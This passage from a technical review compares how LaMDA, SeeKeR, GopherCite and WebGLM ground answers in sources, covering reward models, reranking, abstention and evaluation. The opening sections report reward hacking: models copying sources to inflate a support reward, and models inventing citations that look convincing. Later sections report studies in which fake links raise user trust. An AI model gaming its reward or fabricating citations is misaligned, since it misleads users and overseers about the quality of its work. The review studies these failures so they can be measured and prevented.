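A model rewarded for the share of its sentences that the sources support can increase its reward by copying more, without getting any better at writing supported sentences itself. For example, if the sources support 95% of copied sentences and 80% of those the model writes itself, raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% increases the reward from 0.86 to 0.92.

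Pham and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and tested it on ASQA. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of correct short answers that appeared in its output fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, even though the reward had risen almost to its maximum. They then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. Across four models, this typically reduced the error rate in such sentences by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own.

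WebGLM's filter has a mild form of the same bias, since it keeps answers that share many words with their sources. GopherCite separates the quote, which must be copied from the source, from the claim, which the model writes in its own words. Raters then judge whether the quote supports the claim. A model could still pass this check easily by repeating the quote as its claim.

Some newer systems directly judge whether a source supports a claim instead of measuring word overlap. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with an automatic judge that rates, on a three-point scale, how well the cited text supports each claim. The agent loses credit for an uncited claim only if the judge decides that the claim needs a citation. Such a judge could accept a correct paraphrase that Rouge-1 would miss, and reject the paragraph about the Australian Open. It can also make mistakes, and running it on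 every claim takes more computation than counting words.

Training on human ratings carries a related risk if the raters don't open the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented citation looks as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. The study tests whether models invent citations partly because training rewards answers that look well supported, and not only because they don't know the right reference. Newer models invent fewer citations, but they still invent some. When constrained decoding works as intended, it prevents GopherCite from inventing citations, because the model can only name a page in its input and quote words that appear there.

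## Choosing among candidate answers by human preference

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Reranking scores several candidate answers and returns the highest-scoring one. LaMDA, GopherCite and WebGLM rerank using scorers trained on human judgements. SeeKeR doesn't rerank, so a bad reply goes to the user even if a second attempt would have been better.

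Reranking can also catch errors that constrained decoding allows, such as a claim of "In 2006" beside a quote that gives 2005. If another candidate has the right year, a scorer that has learned to recognise whether a quote supports a claim should score it higher.

### LaMDA: rating one reply at a time

To train LaMDA's scorer, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other workers marked each reply for three qualities. A reply is sensible if it fits the conversation and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it suits this conversation but not many others, so "Me too" fails as a response to "I love Eurovision". It is interesting if it is likely to catch someone's attention or is unexpected, witty or insightful. Five workers judged each reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three answered "yes". Workers rated replies from another 8,000 conversations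 for safety.

The model that writes the replies also predicts these ratings. After a reply, the program adds the name of a quality and reads off the probability that the model gives to a rating of 1. This is cheap, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply and needs only a few more tokens for each rating. The program drops replies whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by

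score = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness a weight of three because that worked well on all their measures. Suppose the model gives a bland "Ok" a 0.95 probability of being sensible, 0.10 of being specific and 0.05 of being interesting, for a score of 3.00. A fuller reply with probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50 scores 3.85, so it ranks higher. Ranking by sensibleness alone would put the bland reply first. In earlier research, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness.

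The formula has no term for factual support. "He is 31 years old right now" is as sensible and specific as the same sentence with the right age. The term for interest could even favour a false claim, since a rater might find a surprising remark about Gascoigne and Miró interesting. LaMDA relies on its research step to remove such claims.

Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining text, kept 800,000 that rated well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The ratings therefore influence both which candidate replies LaMDA writes and which one it sends.

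### GopherCite: learning from comparisons

GopherCite's raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quote, and chose the one they preferred. If only one answer was both supported and plausible, the instructions told them to prefer it. Otherwise they could use their own judgement, favouring answers that were helpful, fluent and quick to read. Their preferences therefore partly reflect whether an answer was supported. The researchers accepted only raters who agreed with them often enough. Of the first 100 people they tried, 24 qualified, and the pool eventually grew to 113.

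The reward model is a 7-billion-parameter relative of Gopher with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its input is the question, the answer and the quoted evidence, but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers from the same material as the raters. It therefore cannot check whether the text around a quote changes the quote's meaning.

Training turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The standard form is

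P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The pairwise loss then penalises the model for giving a low probability to the rater's choice:

L_pref = −[m · log P + (1 − m) · log(1 − P)]

Here m is 1 if the rater preferred A, 0 if the rater preferred B, and ½ for a tie. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if the rater preferred B. For a tie, the loss is 0.81, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal.

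This loss depends only on the difference between the scores. It would be the same if both answers scored ten points higher, so it teaches the model nothing about whether either answer is good enough to show a user. Menick and colleagues therefore gave the model a second task, which is to predict whether raters found each answer supported and plausible:

L_S&P = −[s · log q + (1 − s) · log(1 − q)]

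The label s is 1 if the answer passed both tests and 0 if it didn't, and q is the model's predicted probability that it passed. The total loss is the average of L_pref and L_S&P.

The training set had 33,242 pairs, more than half of them answers to Natural Questions. People had compared the answers in all but 5,817 pairs, which the researchers built from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had marked as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. A program turned each claim into a question such as "Is it true that ...?" and offered the answers "yes" and "no" with the same quote. In other pairs, the answers were identical, but one had the right quote and the other had random sentences. The reward model could do well on these pairs only by comparing the answer with the evidence. When the researchers rated 50 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with 87% of the automatic labels, so roughly one label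 in eight may be wrong.

### Training the answering model on the reward

A reward model can also change how the answering model writes. In reinforcement learning, GopherCite's model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint, the model could end up giving one type of high-scoring answer every time. Menick and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the supervised model with which this training began:

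loss = (1 − α) · L_RL + α · KL

L_RL falls as the expected reward rises. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the starting ones. In its usual form it is

KL = Σ π(v) · log(π(v) / π₀(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. If the starting model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, a shift to 90% and 10% makes the sum 0.37, and a shift to 100% and 0% makes it 0.69. A larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point and its answers more varied, but lowers the reward somewhat. The researchers tried 0.05 and 0.1 and used 0.1.

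Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, but only once, during training, and afterwards generating one answer per question can be enough. Reranking with 64 candidates requires running a 280-billion-parameter model 64 times for every question.

### What the reward model added

The table shows the share of GopherCite's answers that raters found supported and plausible, with and without reranking.

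| Questions | Training of the answering model | First answer | Best of several | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Supervised only | 50.4% | 80.0% (64 candidates) | 29.6 |
| Natural Questions | With reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (64 candidates) | 13.9 |
| ELI5 | Supervised only | 36.4% | 57.9% (64 candidates) | 21.5 |
| ELI5 | With reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (16 candidates) | 20.6 |

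The tests used 115 and 121 questions, and each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. The gains from reranking are much too large to be chance. Reinforcement learning also helped when the system returned its first answer, by about ten points on each set. Combining the two methods gave the best result on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions, where the supervised model did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning when both had 64 candidates. It led by only six questions, which could be chance, but WebGPT's developers had seen the same pattern.

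Menick and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. They also trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions during reinforcement learning, which tuned the model towards longer explanations. The first reason fits the Natural Questions results well. The reinforced model was ahead on first answers, so it hadn't become worse at these questions, and it fell behind only when there were several candidates to choose from. On ELI5, however, it gained about as much from 16 candidates as the supervised model did from 64. Loss of variety can't have hurt it much there, and the emphasis on ELI5 questions may explain the difference.

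Adding candidates brings diminishing gains and can make answers worse. On ELI5, the share of the reinforced model's answers that raters found plausible fell as the number of candidates grew. This is probably because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a poor answer that it overrates. The researchers reported the result for 16 candidates because that number had done best on these same questions, so the 66.9% may be slightly too high.

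### Why 64 attempts don't reach 100%

On Natural Questions, the supervised model's first answer succeeds 50.4% of the time. If each of the 64 candidates were an independent attempt with that chance of success, the chance that all of them failed would be

(1 − 0.504)^64 ≈ 3 × 10^−20

If the attempts were independent, a perfect scorer would find a good answer almost every time. For ELI5, the same calculation gives about 3 chances in ten trillion that all 64 candidates from the supervised model fail, and about 1 in 20,000 that all 16 from the reinforcement-learned model do. The actual success rates were 80.0% in the earlier case and 57.9% and 66.9% in the two ELI5 cases, so either the attempts are far from independent or the scorer misses many good answers.

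Attempts at the same question can't be fully independent, since they share the model and the search results. Suppose the model has no chance on 20% of questions and a 63% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its first answers would succeed 50.4% of the time (0.80 × 0.63), and choosing among 64 candidates with a perfect scorer would succeed 80.0% of the time, exactly as observed. The observed figures would also result if every question had a good candidate among the 64 and the reward model failed to select it one time in five.

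A better reward model would help only if the current one misses good candidates. If there are no good candidates, the system needs better pages or a better answering model. Raters would have to judge all 64 candidates for each question to show which explanation is right, but the published results cover only the chosen answers. GopherCite's candidates probably vary more than most because the system cycles through up to ten pages, so one bad page can't spoil them all. Part of the shortfall may also come from strict raters, who accepted only 83.5% of the human answers and evidence that came with the dataset.

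### Abstention

GopherCite can also abstain when its best candidate scores below a threshold. Menick and colleagues trained the answering model always to answer directly, so abstention depends entirely on this threshold, which a developer can change without retraining. WebGPT instead learned from human examples, some of them evasive, when to evade a question.

The pairwise loss only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same for a question about tennis as for one about tax. With this loss alone, a single threshold might not work for all questions. The second training task sets a common standard, because the model has to predict whether each answer is supported and plausible. This may be why one threshold worked well in practice.

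When GopherCite answered about 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were supported and plausible. The researchers also tried having it decline to answer when the answering model gave its answer a low probability. This worked less well than using the reward score, perhaps because a model can assign high probability to its wording without having good evidence.

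Raising the quality of answers also means losing some good ones. The table shows roughly what happens to 100 questions of each kind, assuming rates of exactly 90% and 80%.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 80 good, 20 bad | 67 good, 33 bad |
| Answering 70 questions | 63 good, 7 bad | 56 good, 14 bad |
| Answers withheld | 17 good, 13 bad | 11 good, 19 bad |

On Natural Questions, the system withholds about 17 good answers for every 13 bad ones. If a good answer earns one point and a bad one loses c points, abstaining raises the score only when c is above about 1.3. On ELI5, the threshold is about 0.6. A medical service might set c much higher than that, while a quiz game might set it near zero. Kalai and colleagues found that tests usually give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests c is zero, so abstaining can only lower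 the score.

### WebGLM: a scorer from forum votes

Liu and colleagues avoided paying raters by using existing votes from question-and-answer forums. They treated an answer with more thumbs-up votes as better than an answer to the same question with fewer, and trained a 6-billion-parameter model to score the better answer higher. Raw votes made poor training data, so they made several corrections.

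WebGLM used only answers with more than three votes, and only questions with at least eight such answers. In early tests, the scorer gave longer answers higher scores than better ones. To correct this, WebGLM cut long answers down to the median length for their question and discarded answers less than half that length. If the median is 200 words, a 500-word answer loses its last 300 words and a 90-word answer is discarded. This removes most of the advantage of length, but the scorer receives only part of some answers, while forum readers voted on the full text.

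Narrow gaps in votes were another problem. Answers ranked third and fourth may differ by a single vote, which is weak evidence that one is better, and scorers trained on such pairs did badly. Liu and colleagues therefore paired only answers more than five places apart, such as the first and the seventh. This left 249,000 pairs from 93,000 questions. They trained the scorer on 230,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 19,000. Even with this much data, the scorer began to memorise its training pairs after little more than one pass through them, so the researchers froze 70% of its layers to slow this down.

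Given pairs of ELI5 answers, the finished scorer picked the one with more votes 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 56.8% for a similar model trained on ELI5 votes. Those scores are low, but votes are a noisy standard. A scorer can still be useful if it reliably rejects the worst candidates, and human ratings of WebGLM's answers suggest that this one does.

| Rating of the answers | Without the scorer | With the scorer |
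|---|---|---|
| Fluency (0 to 3) | 2.797 | 2.829 |
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 2.757 | 2.810 |
| Citation accuracy (0 to 3) | 2.723 | 2.757 |
| Truthfulness (0 to 1) | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| Objectivity, or reliance on the references (0 to 1) | 0.961 | 0.943 |
| Redundancy (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.039 | 0.021 |

In a test of 272 questions, the rise in truthfulness would mean about one untruthful answer instead of eight. The fall in objectivity would mean about five more answers with information that isn't in the references. This fall is small enough to be chance, but there is a good reason to expect it. The scorer's input includes the question and the answer but not the references. It can therefore give a higher score to an answer that includes a true and helpful fact from the model's memory, even though a user couldn't confirm that fact in the references.

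GopherCite's reward model, by contrast, takes the quote as input and was trained on judgments from raters who were told to put support first. Liu and colleagues used their scorer only for reranking and left out reinforcement learning because it needs too much computation. Leaving it out may have limited the side effect, since training on such a reward would have encouraged the answering model to write from memory more often.

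### Whether people prefer supported answers

If people preferred supported answers, developers could get good citations just by training on votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, tested this on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous search systems and voted for the better answer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

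They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as GopherCite's pairwise formula. To the difference in the two systems' general strength, it adds a term for each feature of the answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength difference + β · feature difference))

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. β was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, so Liu and colleagues were right to worry about length. On questions about simple facts, β for length was less than half as large.

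To test whether citation quality affected users' preferences, the researchers had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. One more unit of supporting citations on the study's normalised scale would raise a system's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57% (β = 0.29). Irrelevant citations had nearly the same effect (β = 0.27), and citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

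These are correlations, and a system that cites many pages may also write better answers in ways the analysis didn't measure. The labels came from a language model, which makes mistakes. The votes weren't random, though, since three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Two randomised experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect, though they measured trust rather than preference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed participants from a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI-written search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw no reference links, while others saw links that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or invented. Links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether they were valid. The effect was stronger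 for people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links relevant to their answer, while others saw links chosen at random from those found for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised trust no more than one did.

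The two experiments disagree about whether bad links are as persuasive as good ones. One possible reason is that an invented link can look suitable, while a link found for someone else's question may look wrong as soon as a reader sees its address. But participants in the second experiment checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), which meant just holding the mouse over a number to see the address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Checking seems to remove the unearned trust, but there were few such cases, and sceptical people may be more likely to check.

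These results mean that reranking depends heavily on the scorer's training data. Suppose one candidate has two good citations, and another has the same two plus three irrelevant ones. A scorer trained on ordinary votes would probably learn to choose the second. GopherCite's raters, by contrast, saw the quote and had to judge whether it supported the answer before stating a preference. WebGLM's scorer was trained on forum answers rather than answers in WebGLM's numbered style, so it had little opportunity to learn to favor numbered citations and none to learn which ones are good.

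Li and Aral also tested answers that highlighted how confident the AI was in each part. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. A developer who showed users a reward score as a measure of confidence might therefore lose votes for being open about uncertainty. This is a reason not to judge abstention by popularity.

### Rewards for factual support

Much of the newer research rewards factual support directly instead of relying on human preference to capture it. Most of it concerns models that direct their own searches, but the scoring problem is the same. A common starting point is to reward a model only when its final answer is right. Training often compares several attempts at one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that if every attempt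 ends in a wrong answer, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt found the right page.

The paper's remedy is an extra reward for useful evidence. A frozen copy of the model reads the question and the retrieved documents, but not the reasoning or queries that led to them. The reward depends on how much the documents raise the probability this copy assigns to the correct answer. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets by 1.03 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.80 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method needs a known correct answer, so it suits questions about dates and names better than ELI5's requests for explanations.

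Even when a search finds good evidence, the model may not use it. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) therefore rewards reasoning steps that depend on the retrieved text, as well as correct answers. This improved results on seven benchmarks and made the model less likely to reason from memory. A similar reward might have countered the drop in objectivity that came with WebGLM's scorer.

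Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, where WebGLM was developed, have since moved to rewards based on citation checks. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) break a complex question into single facts that the model must establish. For the question about the age of Nadal's coach, the model would have to name the coach, cite a page for each fact it relied on, and connect those facts to its final answer. Combining a reward for these steps with one for the right answer gave consistently better results than the answer reward alone, and it discouraged the model from taking shortcuts without evidence for every step.

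These rewards still depend on how someone defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* weights the content of citations at 0.6 and their structure at 0.4, so a well-formatted answer can earn some credit for citations that support little. Its automatic judge may also call a statement fully supported when the source backs most of it, whereas GopherCite's raters had to be convinced of the whole answer. The judge could therefore accept a date that is wrong by one year, which the raters could reject.

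Another limitation of GopherCite's reward model is that the only evidence it receives is the quote the answering model selected, so it cannot account for other pages that contradict that quote. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains reward models that take as input the question, all the retrieved pages, the answer and its citation links. These models assess how the answer deals with conflicts between sources, and whether sources that agree are independent or repeat the same original.

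## How well the four systems performed

Most of the tests described so far changed one part of a system and kept the rest fixed. The developers also tested their finished systems, mainly by having people judge the answers. These results date from 2022 and 2023, and each team designed its own test.

### LaMDA

Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA write the next reply to 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, one of the conversation datasets later used to train SeeKeR. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply made factual claims and, if so, whether they could verify those claims in a known source. The majority view counted. LaMDA's groundedness, the share of replies with factual claims that passed this check, was 73.2%. In one published failure, from a conversation about the fashion designer Alexander McQueen, LaMDA recommended the film *The Queen* as a display of his designs. LaMDA's citation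 accuracy was 65%.

The researchers also measured informativeness, which divides the number of supported replies by all replies, including those that make no claims. Together, the two measures show how often LaMDA made claims at all:

share of replies with claims = informativeness / groundedness = 62.3 / 73.2 ≈ 85%

The last two columns below follow from the first two in this way. All three rows are for the 137-billion-parameter model.

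| Training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| Also fine-tuned to search (the finished LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

About two-thirds of the rise in groundedness came before LaMDA learned to search. Learning to search mainly led LaMDA to state more facts that sources support, which helps people who want information. It barely changed the share of replies with unsupported claims, so it did little to protect people from being misled.

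Crowdworkers also wrote replies to some of the same conversations. They scored much higher than LaMDA on both measures when they had search tools, but were less informative than LaMDA without them. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that these workers may be a weak standard, because they had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies. A careful researcher would presumably have beaten LaMDA by more.

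In a separate test, people talked to LaMDA while it played the role of Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain. Raters looked up what it said and found that about 30% of its replies contained facts they could not trace to a known source. The comparable figure from the main test, also as a share of all replies, is 23%. Users in this test were probably asking for facts in most turns, giving LaMDA more chances to get one wrong. The sample was also small, with 600 turns divided among four chatbots. Raters found 65% of the Everest replies helpful, meaning both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model in the same role.

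### SeeKeR against BlenderBot

Shuster and colleagues compared SeeKeR with two earlier Facebook chatbots of similar size. BlenderBot 1 does not search the web. BlenderBot 2 does, but it writes its reply directly from the retrieved pages, with no separate knowledge sentence.

A crowdworker played a role, such as a railroad worker, and chatted with one of the systems until the conversation had 15 messages. The crowdworker rated each of the system's replies as it arrived. A reply counted as knowledgeable if it contained some correct information and as factually incorrect if some of it was wrong, so one reply could be both. Each system had 100 conversations and received about 800 ratings.

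The researchers also rebuilt both BlenderBots with SeeKeR's pretraining, which used general web text as well as Reddit discussions.

| System | Knowledgeable | Engaging | Both | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 36.2% | 78.7% | 28.8% | 9.1% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 83.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| BlenderBot 1, rebuilt | 36.3% | 79.2% | 27.5% | 4.8% |
| BlenderBot 2, rebuilt | 67.9% | 76.0% | 53.2% | 4.5% |
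| SeeKeR | 46.5% | 90.4% | 44.0% | 3.9% |

In the paper's main comparison, SeeKeR easily beats the original BlenderBot 2. But the original was a weak baseline, less knowledgeable than BlenderBot 1, which can't search. When rebuilt with better pretraining, BlenderBot 2 was far more knowledgeable than SeeKeR. Because better pretraining alone produced a larger gain, SeeKeR's lead over the original can't be credited to the knowledge sentence. The researchers suggest that pretraining on general text teaches a model to make more use of its input.

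SeeKeR's advantage over the rebuilt BlenderBot 2 was that it used facts more engagingly. People found 94.7% of its knowledgeable replies engaging, compared with 78.3% for the rebuilt system. The rebuilt system still gave more replies that were both knowledgeable and engaging, because it gave so many more knowledgeable ones. The two systems differed in their fine-tuning data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge sentence.

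In a second test, crowdworkers read pairs of finished conversations and chose the better system, with about 70 judgements per pair of systems. They found SeeKeR more knowledgeable than the original BlenderBot 2 in 67% of comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. They also found it more knowledgeable than the rebuilt version in 57% of comparisons. That result could be chance, but the reply-by-reply ratings had favoured the rebuilt version. On engagingness, SeeKeR beat the original BlenderBot 2 in only 52% of comparisons, although it had led by a wide margin in the live conversations.

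### SeeKeR on recent news

The test on 100 news topics from January 2022, in which SeeKeR continued a sentence about recent developments, also included models without search.

| Model | Some true information | Some false information | Mentions the last two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, no search | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no search | 58% | 62% | 4% |
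| SeeKeR, 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 58% | 15% |
| SeeKeR, 3 billion parameters | 55% | 42% | 19% |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-2 and the smaller SeeKeR, which is a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size. SeeKeR gave true information three times as often as GPT-2 and false information less often.

A completion can contain both true and false information. GPT-3's percentages for the two add up to 120%, so at least 20 of its 100 completions must have contained both. Shuster and colleagues describe SeeKeR as more factual than GPT-3, but this is doubtful for the smaller SeeKeR. It gave false information four percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and GPT-3 gave true information more often. The claim is better supported for the 3-billion-parameter SeeKeR, which had 20 fewer completions with false information than GPT-3 and about as many with true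 information. However, 81 of its 100 completions lacked the recent news that the prompt asked for.

This larger SeeKeR is the version trained for both dialogue and text continuation. In the live conversations, people marked only 2.9% of its replies as factually incorrect, but on the news topics, raters with internet access found false information in 42% of its completions. The rates differ partly because chats include small talk, while the news task always requires facts. The people chatting also had a three-minute limit per turn and probably missed many errors, so a low error rate in the live test is weak evidence of accuracy.

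### GopherCite

Menick and colleagues removed any Natural Questions item whose question, answer or source page also appeared in the training data, which left 307 questions. Raters could skip questions, and only 115 had ratings for every system. If raters tended to skip questions that were hard to judge, those 115 may be easier than average.

Menick and colleagues kept only ELI5 questions whose top-rated Reddit answer contained a link and was of ordinary length. They drew 150 of these at random, and 121 received all the necessary ratings. They note that this filter favours clear questions that a source can answer. It also selects better human answers than usual, which makes the comparison with people harder for GopherCite.

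Three raters judged each answer. The table shows the share of answers to the 115 Natural Questions items that they found supported and plausible.

| Answer and evidence | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Human answer with the Wikipedia paragraph that annotators had marked | 83.5% ± 5.7 |
| GopherCite's best version | 80.0% ± 6.1 |
| FiD-DPR | 58.3% ± 7.6 |
| Human answer with the sentence that best matches it in wording | 51.3% ± 7.7 |
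| Human answer with the first sentence of the page | 19.1% ± 6.0 |
| Human answer with a random sentence from the page | 3.5% ± 2.8 |

The margins are 90% confidence intervals, calculated as

1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of good answers and n is the number of questions. At the more usual 95% level, GopherCite's margin would be 7.3 points instead of 6.1. It was only four questions behind the human reference, so the test can't show which is better.

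FiD-DPR was a leading question-answering system at the time. It retrieves Wikipedia passages with a dense retriever and combines them using fusion-in-decoder, as SeeKeR does. It doesn't select a quote, so the researchers attached its highest-ranked passage that contained the answer as evidence. Some of its 22-point deficit may be due to this makeshift evidence. The last three rows use the same human answers as the first row, but the score falls as low as 3.5% when the evidence is poor.

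On the ELI5 questions, the best version of GopherCite scored 66.9% ± 7.0. There was no human reference for this measure, because Reddit answers don't come with marked evidence.

Raters also chose directly between GopherCite's answers and human ones, with a tie counting as half a win. On Natural Questions, they preferred GopherCite 49.5% of the time (± 7.8). The human answers there were short answers paired with Wikipedia paragraphs from the dataset, and they weren't written to appeal to readers. The Reddit answers were a harder test because their authors were trying to explain something and other users had voted them to the top. To make the styles more alike, the researchers merged each GopherCite claim and its quote into one passage. Raters preferred GopherCite 42.9% of the time (± 7.4), so they probably favored the human answers, though the interval just reaches 50%.

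### WebGLM

OpenAI had not released WebGPT, so Liu and colleagues used the 272 questions whose WebGPT answers OpenAI had published on a demonstration website. They collected answers to the same questions from WebGLM and from Perplexity.ai, a commercial service that answers questions from search results. Fifteen raters with master's-level education saw all the answers to a question side by side, which makes the scores easier to compare than if different people had rated each system. But WebGPT's answers were more than a year older, so WebGLM could use newer pages.

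| Criterion | WebGLM (10B) | WebGPT (175B) | WebGPT (13B) | Perplexity.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (0 to 3): grammar, spelling and word choice | 2.829 | 2.457 | 2.692 | 2.718 |
| Correctness (0 to 3): how fully and accurately the question is answered | 2.810 | 2.889 | 2.102 | 2.321 |
| Citation accuracy (0 to 3): few wrong or missing reference numbers | 2.757 | 2.837 | 2.769 | 2.512 |
| Objectivity (0 to 1): all information comes from the references | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.726 |
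| Truthfulness (0 to 1): no contradictions or visible falsehoods | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.872 | 0.975 |
| Redundancy (0 to 1, lower is better): repeated facts or sentences | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.032 |

WebGLM's answers were much more correct than those of the WebGPT model of similar size, and nearly as correct as those of a WebGPT model with 17 times as many parameters. Both WebGPT models scored slightly higher for citation accuracy and objectivity.

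Raters judged truthfulness from their own knowledge and left the score blank if they couldn't tell, so the near-perfect score of 0.998 means that they very rarely recognised a falsehood. They could easily have missed a wrong date in an answer about an obscure subject.

Liu and colleagues then drew 200 of the questions at random, removed the citation marks from the answers and added a human-written answer for each question. Evaluators ranked the five answers to each question by quality. WebGLM ranked above the human answer 43% of the time, the larger WebGPT 45%, Perplexity.ai 21% and the smaller WebGPT 18%. WebGLM and the larger WebGPT effectively tied, since the two-point difference between them amounts to four questions.

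These human answers may not have set a high standard. One published example uses two awkward sentences to explain why a film seems shorter on a second viewing, ending with "feel the time has become faster". Removing the citation marks also took away the feature that WebGLM's developers had worked hardest to train. The ranking therefore shows how much people liked the text, but gives little evidence of whether they could check it.

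### Why these results cannot rank the systems

The table brings together the main results.

| System | Test | Judges | Basis for judging facts | Main result | Share or average of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 784 conversation turns | Three crowdworkers per reply | Any known source | 73.2% grounded | Replies that make claims |
| SeeKeR | 100 live conversations | The person in the conversation | What they knew or could check in three minutes | 46.5% knowledgeable | All replies |
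| GopherCite | 115 short factual questions and 121 requests for explanations | Three raters per answer | The quote and page title, plus what they knew | 80.0% and 66.9% supported and plausible | All questions |
| WebGLM | 272 questions from WebGPT's website | Fifteen raters with master's-level education | Their own knowledge | 2.810 out of 3 for correctness | All answers |

The figures in the results column don't reliably rank the systems, even though GopherCite's is the highest and SeeKeR's the lowest. LaMDA's figure leaves out replies that make no claims, while SeeKeR's includes them. It is better to compare SeeKeR's 46.5% with LaMDA's informativeness score of 62.3%, because both measure the share of all replies that contain correct or supported information. Even this comparison is imperfect, because LaMDA was answering turns from conversations about Wikipedia topics, while SeeKeR was chatting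 with people who could steer the conversation towards or away from facts.

The way judges check facts can affect scores more than the choice of system. The same human answers scored from 3.5% to 83.5% depending on the evidence shown with them, and the same SeeKeR model had an apparent error rate of 2.9% in one test and 42% in another. These ranges are much wider than the gaps between the systems in the table.

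Similar results can also be misleading. On ELI5, GopherCite beat human answers 42.9% of the time and WebGLM did so 43% of the time. But GopherCite's raters saw its evidence and compared its answers with the top-rated ones on Reddit, while WebGLM's raters saw its answers without citations and compared them with human answers of uncertain quality. Menick and colleagues similarly warn about comparing GopherCite's preference figures with WebGPT's, because the questions and raters were different.

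Scores on questions from the same dataset aren't directly comparable either. WebGLM scored 60.8 on 400 questions from Natural Questions, and GopherCite scored 80.0% on 115. WebGLM's figure is a standard question-answering score that doesn't depend on citations. GopherCite's score came from human raters, who could reject a correct answer because its quote was poor but could also accept a reasonable answer that differed from the one in the dataset. Converting one score into the other would require rating the answers again.

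### What a shared test would need

A fair test would give all four systems the same questions, written after the developers had collected their training data. Some questions should make sense alone, and others should depend on an earlier turn of a conversation, as "How old was Hillary then?" does. A test with only one kind would favour either the systems that forward a question unchanged or those that write their own queries. Every system should use the same search engine on the same stored copy of the web, so that none benefits from newer pages.

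Separate groups of raters should then judge truth, support and preference. One group would check each answer against facts researched beforehand, without seeing the system's evidence. A second would see the answer and its evidence, and judge only whether the evidence is enough to support the answer. A third would choose which answer they prefer. For SeeKeR, the test would have to show the knowledge sentence and its source page. Each result should be reported as a share of all questions, with "I don't know" counted separately, so that a system can't raise its score by declining to answer.

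The sample would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

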